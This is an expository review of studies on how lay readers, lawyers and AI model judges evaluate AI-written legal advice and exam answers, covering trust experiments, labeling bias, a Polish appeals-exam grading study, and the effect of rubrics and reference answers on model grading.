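In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with UK-based adults recruited through Prolific. They wrote 18 questions modeled on posts in a British legal advice forum, six each on traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and so did three lawyers, one for each field. The lawyers didn't see the model's answers or know how the researchers would use their own, although the traffic lawyer was a coauthor of the study.

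In the first experiment, 100 participants each read all 18 questions with one answer per question, nine by the model and nine by the lawyers. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. The researchers told only half the participants whether the model or a lawyer had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the test with 78 new participants, none of whom were told.

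| Experiment | Participants | Average for the model's advice | Average for the lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, author hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1, author shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2, author hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The model's lead was small. It was statistically significant in both groups that didn't know who wrote the advice, but not in the group that did. If the differences between each participant's average ratings for the two sources follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first group that didn't know and 64% in the second rated the model's advice higher. Participants rated both sources highly, so they were fairly willing to act on almost any of the advice they read.

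In the third experiment, 110 other participants rated how likely each text was to come from a model or a lawyer. They could tell the two apart, but not well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.59. This means that, given one text of each kind, a participant would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, so length can't explain the preference. They were also harder to read, averaging 72 on Lix, a readability index based on sentence length and the share of long words, against 57 for the lawyers' answers. Lix scores of 60 or more count as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this. The American contracts professors who preferred models' answers in a blind comparison also tended to choose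 the text that was harder to read, although they favored longer answers.

Three of the model's answers originally opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer". Participants in the first two experiments saw these phrases, but the researchers removed them for the third. The phrases probably explain little of the gap in the first two experiments. To produce the whole gap, they would have had to raise each of the three answers by about 2.9 points in the first experiment and about 1.6 points in the second.

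A bigger limitation is that only three lawyers wrote the advice. They worked unpaid and had to fit their advice into a short paragraph, a format lawyers rarely use with clients. The researchers also shortened the property lawyer's long answers and checked with legal experts that the cuts hadn't changed the meaning. The second experiment used the same answers as the first, so it shows the preference holds for other readers, but it doesn't show whether the preference holds for other lawyers or newer models.

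### Willingness to act is not a legal grade

Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether any of the advice was correct, so a participant who gave the model's answer an 8 may have recognized good advice or missed a serious mistake.

Some of the answers clearly differ in substance. One question came from a homeowner whose council had rejected a colored metal fence and demanded plain timber. The model's answer was to comply with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that those rules don't restrict its color or material. Exceptions may apply in a conservation area or national park, or if the house is a listed building. A homeowner who followed the model's advice might give up a fence that the law allows.

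In another question, a man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model accepted this name and described the offense as causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the offense would be breaching a traffic order for that road. The man would then need to find out whether such an order existed, because he may have a defense if it didn't. A reader who doesn't know the statutes has no reason to question the model's answer, which repeats the name in the question.

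Each participant saw only one of the two answers to a question, so they couldn't notice when the answers conflicted. Seeing both would have shown that at least one was doubtful, but a lay reader would still have had to work out which.

The rating also depends on the action an answer recommends. In the three pairs of answers that the study prints in full, all three of the model's answers end by suggesting a solicitor or another adviser, while only one of the lawyers' does. A reader can feel confident about calling a solicitor without believing any of the answer's legal claims. If the other 15 pairs follow this pattern, it could explain part of the model's lead.

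Researchers could test lay raters directly by comparing their ratings with lawyers' grades of the same answers, or by planting errors and counting how many the raters notice. There appears to be no published study of either kind for legal answers, though a thorough search might find one. Schneiders and colleagues published all 36 answers and the individual ratings, so a few lawyers could grade those answers for accuracy, and researchers could then check whether laypeople were more willing to act on the correct ones. In its research project *Responsible Employment of Generative AI for Legal Services*, Horizon plans to assess the legal soundness of a model's advice and run trust experiments with both laypeople and legal experts.

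Another way to use lay readers is to test what they understood. Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a real court decision or an AI-generated summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. The students with the summary couldn't answer them fully or correctly. Such a test can expose gaps in a summary without asking students to grade it. But any short summary will do badly if the questions ask for details that only the excerpt contains. A lawyer also has to supply the correct answers, since students who read a summary with the wrong holding may all confidently repeat the error.

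### Labels and warnings

In the first experiment, the model's lead fell from 0.49 points to 0.12 when participants were told who wrote the advice. Ratings rose by 0.56 points for the lawyers' advice and by 0.19 for the model's. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer more. However, the evidence that naming the author changed the model's lead is weak. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the Bayes factor was about 1.6, meaning that the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if naming the author affected the lead as if it didn't.

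Warnings may not have much effect either. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reports a survey experiment with over 900 participants. Of these, 21% had already used a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of those users found the advice credible and acted on it. The experiment then randomly assigned participants to five groups. Three groups saw a weak, medium or strong warning, one saw a marketing claim about GPT-4's bar exam results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone read a legal scenario, said what they would do, asked a chatbot for advice and rated that advice.

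Neither the warnings nor the marketing claim had a statistically significant effect on trust. Stronger warnings had modest but inconclusive effects. With about 180 people per group, a comparison of two groups would usually detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. The warnings resembled those on popular chatbots, so the result suggests that such notices don't make people much more cautious. It doesn't show whether the participants were wrong to trust the advice. Trust, like willingness to act, is a useful measure of lay judgment only if it falls when the advice is bad.

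Labels can also distort experts' grades. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024), 33 lawyers and 42 law students rated two Czech acknowledgments of debt, one-page documents in which a debtor confirms what is owed. People had written both without using AI. Each participant saw one document labeled "AI-generated" and the other labeled "human-crafted", with the labels swapped for about half of them. The table shows the average scores for correctness, from 1 to 5.

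| Document | Labeled AI-generated | Labeled human-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, about 200 words | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Longer, about 250 words | 4.44 | 4.87 |

The same document scored 0.43 to 0.50 points lower with the AI label than with the human label. That was slightly more than the difference between the two documents when both had the same label. The label had a similar effect on language scores, which averaged 3.97 with the AI label and 4.55 with the human one.

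The lawyers gave average correctness scores of 4.24 with the AI label and 4.55 with the human label. The gap was larger among students (4.19 against 4.81), but the difference between lawyers and students wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that experience reduces the bias.

Participants gave lower scores for "correctness" when a document was labeled as AI, but none of them claimed in their comments that either document failed to meet the legal requirements. They criticized the wording, structure and level of detail instead, and did so more often under the AI label.

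The study had no unlabeled version, so the AI label may have lowered the scores or the human label may have raised them. Participants also saw both labels and may have guessed that the researchers wanted a comparison. Still, a study that uses lawyers' grades as a standard should hide who wrote each text. Otherwise a model judge that hasn't seen the labels could disagree with the lawyers only because the labels biased their grades.

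### When legal training isn't needed

Non-lawyers can grade some legal answers reliably if an expert has already worked out the law. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on South Korean fire-safety rules, using 876 questions that the National Fire Agency had answered on a public petition portal. Two of the researchers, who work in data science, marked GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect with the agency's official answer and the relevant legal texts in front of them. The agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.88, and the researchers write that reliable marking was possible "even without specialized legal expertise".

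For example, one question asked whether the floor area of a building with an open corridor along one side should be measured to the corridor's outer edge or to the inner wall. The fire-safety decree takes its definition of floor area from a building decree, which measures it from the centerlines of walls, columns or similar partitions. Answering the question requires finding the building decree and knowing that its definition applies. A marker who has the official answer only has to check whether the model's answer uses the centerlines.

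Legal training matters much more without that help. In the invented bakery case, a lay rater has little reason to doubt the short, confident answer "A buyer has two years to complain". A lawyer's note that two years is only the outer limit would let the rater catch the mistake, but the rater would still have to judge whether a candidate had argued well that seven weeks was reasonable.

The kappa of 0.88 measures only how well the two markers agreed with each other. No lawyer marked the same answers, so both markers could have missed the same legal problem. They were also not typical laypeople, because the research team had matched all 876 questions to the provisions that answer them and must have learned a good deal about fire-safety law by doing so. An online participant seeing these texts for the first time might do worse.

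GPT-4o also graded the answers, using the official answers but not the legal texts. It agreed with the human markers on 88.3% of the answers (kappa = 0.74). When they disagreed, the model was usually stricter. Of all the answers, 10.8% passed with the human markers but failed with the model, and only 0.9% did the reverse. The model tended to mark down answers that gave more detail than the official one. The human markers may have accepted these answers because they could look up the extra details in the legal texts.

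### People who go to court without a lawyer

About three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one self-represented litigant, someone who brings or defends a case without a lawyer. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that these litigants are the most likely to get a wrong answer from a model and the least able to notice the error.

Lou and Shin argue first that litigants may leave out important facts when they talk to the model, bury them in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law. They cite an experiment in which retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated claims drafted by laypeople below those drafted by lawyers on average. Lou and Shin also added typos or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice questions from *LEXam*, and three OpenAI models generally scored lower. They call this test a primer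 rather than firm evidence.

A lawyer can adjust how much to rely on an answer, but a litigant may take its authoritative tone as a sign that it is right, especially if it confirms what the litigant already believed. Lou and Shin don't measure this. It is plausible for errors about the law, but litigants know what happened in their case, so they can spot factual errors that an outside lawyer might miss.

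Laypeople have more trouble spotting errors that result from facts they never mentioned. Suppose the bakery's owner doesn't know that the time limit starts when the fault is discovered, and so doesn't tell the model that a technician needed a month to find it. The model answers that the complaint came too late. The owner sees nothing wrong, because the answer fits everything in the question. A lawyer would ask when the bakery discovered the fault.

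Even lawyers often can't find an error just by reading the answer. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders' views on AI, one participant described asking legal research tools questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The answers sounded reasonable, and the participant had to read the cited cases to discover that they didn't say what the tools claimed. Legal training helped because the participant knew to check the cases and could understand them. Litigants can also try to read the cases, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that those without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage.

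People may learn to check only after a bad experience. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Indian law students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey can't show which came first, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. If experience teaches people to check, a litigant with only one case may not learn in time for it to help.

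Sometimes the problem with legal advice is an option it leaves out. The University of Sussex's *AI as a Legal Advisor* describes a client of the university's law clinic who had used AI and was set on going to court over a family matter. She was right that she could, and checking every statement about that right would have turned up no error, but she hadn't considered mediation. The clinic's supervising solicitor said that most solicitors would advise settling and treat court as a last resort. This single anecdote doesn't show how often models leave out such options.

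## Why do fluent but legally wrong answers pass?

A well-written answer that gets the law wrong can pass because the grader doesn't know the law, or notices the mistake but takes off too few points. Good writing helps such an answer, but it is only part of the explanation. In a Polish exam, a model judge gave very high marks to three judgments that the examiners failed, including one that was badly written.

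### The Polish appeals exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, for example when a bidder claims that the buyer wrongly rejected its offer. Lawyers who want to join the Chamber take a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, the judgment needs at least 50 of 100 points and must not contain a cardinal error, which is an error so grave that the judgment fails whatever its score.

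*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the smaller Polish model Bielik on the 2025 exam. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes, commentary and earlier rulings. The exam's own committee and GPT-4o each graded the judgments the models wrote. GPT-4o used eight criteria from the committee's documents and a key that set out the correct legal analysis in twelve points.

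In the exam case, a bidder submitted an incomplete document and the buyer rejected its offer. According to the key, Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law required the buyer to ask for the missing material first, so the bidder should win. The table shows the committee's points before the slash and GPT-4o's after it.

| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
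| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic or wording of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The committee found cardinal errors in all three judgments and would have disqualified them even if they had scored 50 points. All three named the wrong number of adjudicators and got the costs wrong. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal, referred to claims that didn't exist and misidentified the core legal issue. Claude's ruling was largely correct, but it cited articles that don't exist and misread others. GPT-4.1 confused the offer with its supporting documents and, according to the committee, "invented a problem not present in the case".

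GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions, while the committee gave none. GPT-4o's totals for the three judgments exceed the committee's by a combined 188 points, of which 146 come from this criterion and the analysis of the facts. The fourth criterion contributes less to the gap, and its scores may not be comparable because it is labeled as logic in the study's tables but covered the wording of the ruling in GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o also hardly distinguished the judgments, with totals 5 points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

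GPT-4o's written comments help explain the scores. It identified that Bielik's judgment relied on the third paragraph of Article 107 when it should have considered the second. This was the central legal point of the case, but GPT-4o called it "a minor discrepancy" and took off two points. It described the provisions Claude cited as "correctly referenced", though some of them don't exist. None of its comments mentioned the number of adjudicators or the costs, although the key covered both.

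The prompt probably contributed to this. It included an instruction to grade like a senior judge, but nothing about cardinal errors or the pass mark. It assigned no points to the twelve items in the key and had no place for the case file or the text of the statute. GPT-4o had to give a score and list problems for each general criterion, so it could complete the form without checking each item in the key.

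The study covers one case, three judgments and one model judge from 2024, GPT-4o. GPT-4o didn't grade any human candidate's work, so we don't know whether it would have given a good judgment more than 90 points. It was also lenient on the Swiss exam answers in *LEXam*, but much less so.

The committee also knew that models had written the judgments. Its members said this didn't affect their grades, but in the Czech labeling experiment, correctness scores were up to an eighth of the scale's range lower under the AI label. An effect that size here would be about 12 points, less than a quarter of the smallest gap between GPT-4o and the committee.

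A professional appearance can mislead experts too. The committee members initially thought the judgments looked valid, but changed their minds after examining the reasoning. They said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A lawyer who only skims a text may therefore make the same mistake as GPT-4o.

### An illustration: the merchant's firm offer

An invented example from American contract law shows how an error can escape a grader even if every sentence about the law is accurate. On June 1, a dealer in restaurant equipment signs a letter offering a café owner an oven for $3,000. The letter promises to keep the offer open until June 30, and the owner pays nothing for this promise. The dealer withdraws the offer on June 10, and the owner tries to accept it on June 15. An answer reads:

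> "The dealer was free to withdraw. A seller may revoke an offer at any time before the buyer accepts. A promise to keep the offer open doesn't change this unless the buyer gave something in return. In *Dickinson v. Dodds*, a seller promised to leave his offer open until Friday, but the promise did not bind him because the buyer had paid nothing for it. The café owner paid nothing either, so the acceptance on June 15 came too late."

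The answer states the common-law rule well, and *Dickinson v. Dodds*, an English decision from 1876, supports it. But that case was about a sale of land and buildings. Section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, changes the rule for merchants. If a merchant promises in a signed writing to keep an offer to buy or sell goods open, the merchant can't revoke it during the stated time, up to three months, even if nobody paid for the promise.

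An oven is goods, the dealer is a merchant, the letter is signed, and June 30 is less than three months away. The dealer therefore had to keep the offer open, and the owner's acceptance created a contract. The answer gets the doctrine wrong and so reaches the opposite result.

| Grader | What the grader would probably notice | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lay rater | A clear answer, a real case with similar facts and a conclusion that follows | The rater may find the result unfair but has nothing to check it against. |
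| Model judge with generic criteria | A stated rule, an authority, an application and a conclusion | A strong model may know section 2-205, but the criteria don't ask which law governs. If it does notice, it may lower only the score for correctness. |
| Lawyer who knows sales law | A merchant, goods and a signed promise | The lawyer looks to section 2-205 first and sees that the advice is wrong. |

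These are predictions, since nobody has tested the three graders on this answer. Checking the citation wouldn't help much, because the case exists and supports what the answer cites it for. To catch the error, the grader has to think of a rule the answer never mentions.

### Can a grader verify what it could not solve?

A grader who has never heard of section 2-205 has no reason to doubt the answer about the oven. The best evidence that model judges have this problem comes from finance. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions a model could answer with those on which it could grade others.

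Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked solutions, each of which took about an hour to create and check. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models each answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers excluded the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

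Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, they saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table shows their agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, no reference | Judge had answered wrongly, its own answer as reference | Judge had answered wrongly, expert's reference |
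|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every model judge did worse on questions it had answered wrongly. Marking single answers as correct or incorrect was even harder. GPT-4o's kappa on that task was 0.46 for questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 for those it had answered wrongly.

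When GPT-4o received an expert's solution, its agreement on the questions it had got wrong rose from 0.30 to 0.83. Its main difficulty was therefore knowing the right answer, though these questions may also be harder to grade. A more serious complication is that the judges had written some of the answers themselves. If a judge had answered a question wrongly, the incorrect answer in a pair could be its own, and Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. This preference may explain part of the drop in agreement.

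The judges also relied on incorrect references. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement with the experts across the five judges fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 when the researchers supplied an expert's solution edited to contain an error. The judges sometimes identified the error and overruled the reference, but usually did not.

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests a similar weakness with questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Each pair contains one right and one wrong answer that otherwise differ little in quality. According to *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, this is meant to stop a judge from relying on length or formatting. Models of the GPT-4 class wrote 350 of the pairs, and models of the Claude 3 class wrote 270.

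In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better on *JudgeBench* than random guessing. That is no longer true of the best models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives two scores for each of seven newer models. All fourteen scores are between 66 and 94, while guessing would score about 50. Newer models can probably verify more answers because they can solve more questions. In law, the remaining errors may be concentrated in areas where the models' knowledge is weak, such as recent amendments or local exceptions, but neither benchmark tests this.

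Lack of knowledge explains only part of the Polish result. GPT-4o probably couldn't have written a passing judgment, since the newer GPT-4.1 failed. But it had the correct analysis in its prompt, and in finance, giving the judge a correct solution largely removed the problem. One difference is that the finance questions had one right answer and a full worked solution, while GPT-4o had to compare a long judgment with twelve short notes. It would also have needed the statute, not just the notes, to find out that an article cited in Claude's judgment doesn't exist.

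### Length, structure and confident language

Graders may also reward features that make a text look competent. Nagl cites studies in which human grades rose with length and legal jargon. Nagl also cites a study in which model judges favored long answers. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* chose the "excellent" answer less often when the weaker one was longer. These patterns don't prove bias, because a longer answer may cover more issues and a better lawyer may use more technical terms.

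Generic criteria probably make the problem worse, because a grader can answer a question about overall quality without checking the law. Feuer and colleagues, cited by Krumdick and colleagues, found that model judges often ignore correctness when they assess quality.

Good style hiding bad law doesn't explain GPT-4o's scores on the Polish exam well. Claude wrote the longest judgment, at more than 3,500 words, and did receive the highest score. But the committee described Bielik's judgment as a draft outline without legal terminology, too short to understand, and gave it 3 of 10 points for language. GPT-4o gave it 8 for language and 85 overall, and even criticized parts of it as wordy. A judge that mainly rewarded fluent writing should have scored Bielik well below the other two.

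GPT-4o may instead have given high scores to anything that had the form of a judgment. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found a similar tendency outside law: compared with human annotators, models overrated documents' relevance to a search far more often than they underrated it. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* shows that when models grade single answers without a reference answer, their scores bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. GPT-4o's scores in the Polish exam bunched in the same way, even though it had an answer key.

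Model judges aren't always lenient, however. GPT-4o was stricter than the human markers on the Korean fire-safety questions, where it only had to decide whether each answer was correct and had an official answer for comparison. In the Polish exam, it had to spread 100 points over eight broad criteria, and an answer can partly satisfy most of them while getting the law wrong.

Style doesn't explain every preference for model-written answers. The features Salinas and colleagues measured explained only part of the contracts professors' preference. The ChatGPT advice that lay readers favored was shorter than the lawyers' advice.

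### How a total hides a decisive error

Even a grader who recognizes the error may pass the answer if the final grade is the sum of separate scores. Suppose a model judge scores the answer about the oven on ten criteria, each worth 10 points. It gives 9 points on each of nine criteria, including clarity, structure and use of authority, and 0 for applying the governing law. The answer gets 81 out of 100, even though it would lead the café owner to give up a valid contract.

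Giving the decisive criterion more weight helps, but it takes a lot of weight to make the answer fail. Let *w* be that criterion's share of the total and *a* the average share of points earned on everything else. If the answer gets 0 on the decisive criterion, its total is:

100 × a × (1 − w)

With *a* at 0.9 and a pass mark of 50, the answer fails only if *w* is above about 44% (1 − 0.5/0.9). Legal provisions make up 30% of the Polish exam, so a judgment that earned no points for them and full marks elsewhere would still score 70. The rule on cardinal errors exists for such cases.

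This effect alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's scores, because GPT-4o gave nearly full marks for legal provisions. But even if it had given 0 for provisions, as the committee did, and left its other scores unchanged, all three judgments would still have passed on points, with totals of 60, 62 and 57. They fail only if the committee's scores for the analysis of the facts also replace GPT-4o's, which lowers the totals to 38, 43 and 36.

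The committee's low marks for the facts make sense, because the legal rule determines which facts matter in a judgment. Someone who applies the wrong rule to the oven case will discuss whether the owner paid for the promise and ignore whether the dealer is a merchant. Treating the criteria as separate can therefore make the error look smaller than it is. But a grader who lowers the mark on every criterion because of one mistake may punish it more than once, which German examination law forbids.

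A rule that certain errors fail the whole answer avoids this problem, but it makes each decision about an error more important. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers contain a cardinal error, and a model judge detects 80% of those errors but also reports one in 5% of the sound answers. It will fail 8 bad answers and between 4 and 5 sound ones, so more than a third of the answers it fails will be sound. The judge also has to recognize which errors are cardinal. GPT-4o found Bielik's central error but rated it minor, so the rule would have changed nothing unless the prompt had also identified that error as decisive.

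### When several models miss the same error

A panel of model judges, like a panel of lawyers, helps only if its members make different mistakes. If each judge wrongly passes 30% of the bad answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 3 judges will pass about 22% of them, and a majority vote of 15 will pass about 5%.

Now suppose that 20 of the 30 percentage points come from errors that all the judges share, such as not knowing about section 2-205. Adding judges will not bring the majority's error rate below 20%. The judges will also agree on those answers, which makes their grades look more reliable than they are.

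*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides evidence of shared errors outside law. It compares three language models with a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of automatic grader. The decision model was confident but wrong on 84 answers, and the median of the three language models' scores gave the same wrong result on 73 of them. Models may be most likely to share confident errors, but the overlap was also large in a broader set. The language models repeated 56% of the decision model's errors in grading medical answers, compared with 28% expected if the errors were independent.

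The panel's median was never more accurate than the best of the three models, and was up to 12.8 percentage points worse. This comparison favors the single model because the researchers chose it using the same answers. Some of the shared "errors" may also be correct grades that disagree with a mistaken human label. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement among models as confirmation.

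The model judges in the mock Thai bar exam and the Strasbourg study may also have shared blind spots, but neither study shows that the judges were wrong.

In the Polish exam, models from three different developers all named the wrong number of adjudicators. All three used the same search system and may have copied the error from similar rulings, so it isn't clear evidence of a shared gap in their training. Karp and colleagues attribute the error partly to their own team's limited knowledge of the procedure. GPT-4o then didn't mention it when grading any of the three judgments. GPT-4o doesn't seem to have favored its own developer's model, since it gave Claude a higher score than GPT-4.1.

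### Are model judges better on facts than on reasoning?

A model judge could plausibly be reliable on facts and unreliable on legal reasoning, and the Polish study offers some support for this. Before the exam, the researchers tested whether models could extract procedural details from 101 cases, such as the date of the appeal, the fee paid and whether the buyer had received a copy. GPT-4o was right about 98% of the time on yes-or-no questions and 97% on the others, averaged across the questions.

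Some of these questions were easy. Only 4% of the appeals were late, for example, so a program that called every appeal timely would have been right 96% of the time. But GPT-4o also did well on a question that required applying a legal rule. It worked out the correct fee in 94% of the cases, using a simplified version of the regulation included in its prompt.

As an examiner, the same model gave 19 to 22 points more than the committee did for the analysis of the facts. This criterion has a misleading name, because it covers whether the evidence was properly assessed and whether the decision follows from it. A judgment can get every date right and still earn few points if it uses the facts to answer the wrong legal question.

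Other studies don't show a consistent advantage for facts either. In *AppellateGen*, a model judge's scores correlated more closely with legal experts' scores on reasoning than on consistency with the facts. How narrow the question is may matter more. "How much was the fee?" has one answer that a model can find in a document, and "How much should it have been?" can be almost as easy to answer if the prompt includes a short regulation. To answer "How good is the factual analysis?", the judge has to decide what counts and how much weight to give it.

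### Choosing a favorite or looking for errors

Professors can also judge model-written answers very differently depending on how they grade them. The contracts professors chose between two answers and mostly preferred the models'. In *Can AI Hold Office Hours?* (2025), Ouellette, Motomura and colleagues instead looked for errors in each answer, and none of the four would recommend the tools to students.

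The professors gave three AI tools the text of a patent-law casebook that two of the professors had written. The tools then used only the book to answer 185 questions, including some that students had asked in the professors' classes. The professors graded each answer as harmful to learning, flawed in some smaller way, or neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Tool | Harmful for learning | Incomplete or minor errors | Neither |
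|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 25% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 31% | 55% |
| NotebookLM | 31% | 32% | 37% |

The contracts professors flagged only 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful. That difference may be partly due to the grading method. Someone who grades a single answer against a familiar book has to decide whether each statement is right, while someone choosing between two answers can prefer the more helpful one without checking every sentence. An error that appears in both answers also doesn't affect the choice.

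But the two studies differ in other ways. Patent law may be harder for models than basic contract law, and the contracts study included a newer model. The two groups of professors may have understood "harmful" differently. The patent professors knew they were grading AI tools, while the contracts professors didn't know who had written each answer.

The patent study also had no answers by professors for comparison. The contracts professors flagged their colleagues' quick answers as harmful over three times as often as the models' answers. Models' answers can therefore be better than a busy professor's and still be wrong too often for students to rely on them. The patent professors didn't expect the tools to save them time either, because they would have to check each answer for errors before passing it on.

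## Does a reference answer or a lawyer's rubric close the gap?

A lawyer's solution or rubric usually brings a model judge's grades closer to lawyers' grades, and the best models then agree with a lawyer about as well as another lawyer does. But the gain depends on the model. No study has tested it on the answers that are hardest to grade fairly, such as a sound argument that the rubric's author didn't expect.

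A reference answer or a lawyer's rubric can supply law that a model judge lacks, such as section 2-205 in the oven case. But the judge also has to use what it is given, and GPT-4o largely failed to do that in the Polish exam.

### Adding a solution and a rubric to the prompt

In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on two sets of German student scripts, with grades from 0 to 18. One set has 71 take-home solutions to a criminal-law case, averaging about 6,600 words. The students had several months and could use any sources, and research assistants graded their solutions. The other set has 16 solutions to a public-law case, averaging about 1,500 words. Students wrote these under exam conditions in five hours, and the instructor who had set the exam graded them.

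Each model graded every script under four prompts. The barest prompt gave little more than the grading range. The other three added the instructor's grading instructions and a rubric, a sample solution or both. The rubric listed the points for each element of an answer. The table shows agreement with the human grades, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Criminal law is before the slash and public law is after it.

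| Model | Barest prompt | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 / 0.57 | 0.48 / 0.86 | 0.43 / 0.68 | 0.57 / 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.47 | 0.09 / 0.36 |

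The full prompt raised agreement with the graders, compared with the barest prompt, for 23 of the 27 models in criminal law and 25 in public law. GPT-5.1 was an exception in both subjects, and it isn't clear why. The neighboring versions, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, both improved, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works with one version will work with the next. GPT-4o improved but still agreed poorly with the graders, especially in criminal law. Its failure in the Polish exam may therefore be due more to that model's weaknesses than to those of model judges in general.

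Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that a rubric helps more than a sample solution because it shows the model how legal quality translates into points. The rubric did help GPT-5 more in both subjects. But of all 27 models, only 16 did better with the rubric alone than with the solution alone in criminal law, and only 15 in public law. The grading instructions were never tested on their own, so they may also account for part of the improvement over the barest prompt.

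GPT-5's QWK of 0.91 in public law equals the agreement between the instructor and assistants who used the same rubric, but the figure is uncertain because it comes from only 16 scripts. With that many scripts, a correlation of 0.91 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 to 0.97, and the interval for a QWK is probably similar. Al Zubaer and colleagues call the public-law result preliminary. Both sets of scripts come from earlier studies, and each covers a single case, so the findings depend on two rubrics.

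Individual grades can be far off even when QWK is 0.91. With both documents in the prompt, GPT-5's grade differed from the instructor's by two or more points on a third of the public-law scripts. About 60% of its grades were too high and 10% were too low.

In criminal law, GPT-5 came within one point of the assistants' grade on 42% of the scripts and missed by two or more points on the other 58%. Human graders might do no better. The study has no second human grade for these scripts, but if the grades of Hufeld's Munich graders follow a bell curve, two of them would come within one point of each other on about 43% of scripts.

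Rubrics also help human graders agree with each other. Nagl reports an earlier experiment with German public-law scripts in which human grades were 5.25 points apart without a point scheme and 2.94 points apart with one. So when a rubric improves a model judge's agreement with lawyers, it may be partly because the lawyers' own grades have become more consistent.

### Grading by the professor's own rubric

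Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain on American exams in *Grading Machines*. As Nagl reports, they had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four law-school finals and compared its grades with the professor's. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 across the exams with an open prompt, and from 0.78 to 0.93 with a compressed version of the professor's rubric. Having GPT-5 score each element of the rubric separately, or compare scripts in pairs, didn't improve on this.

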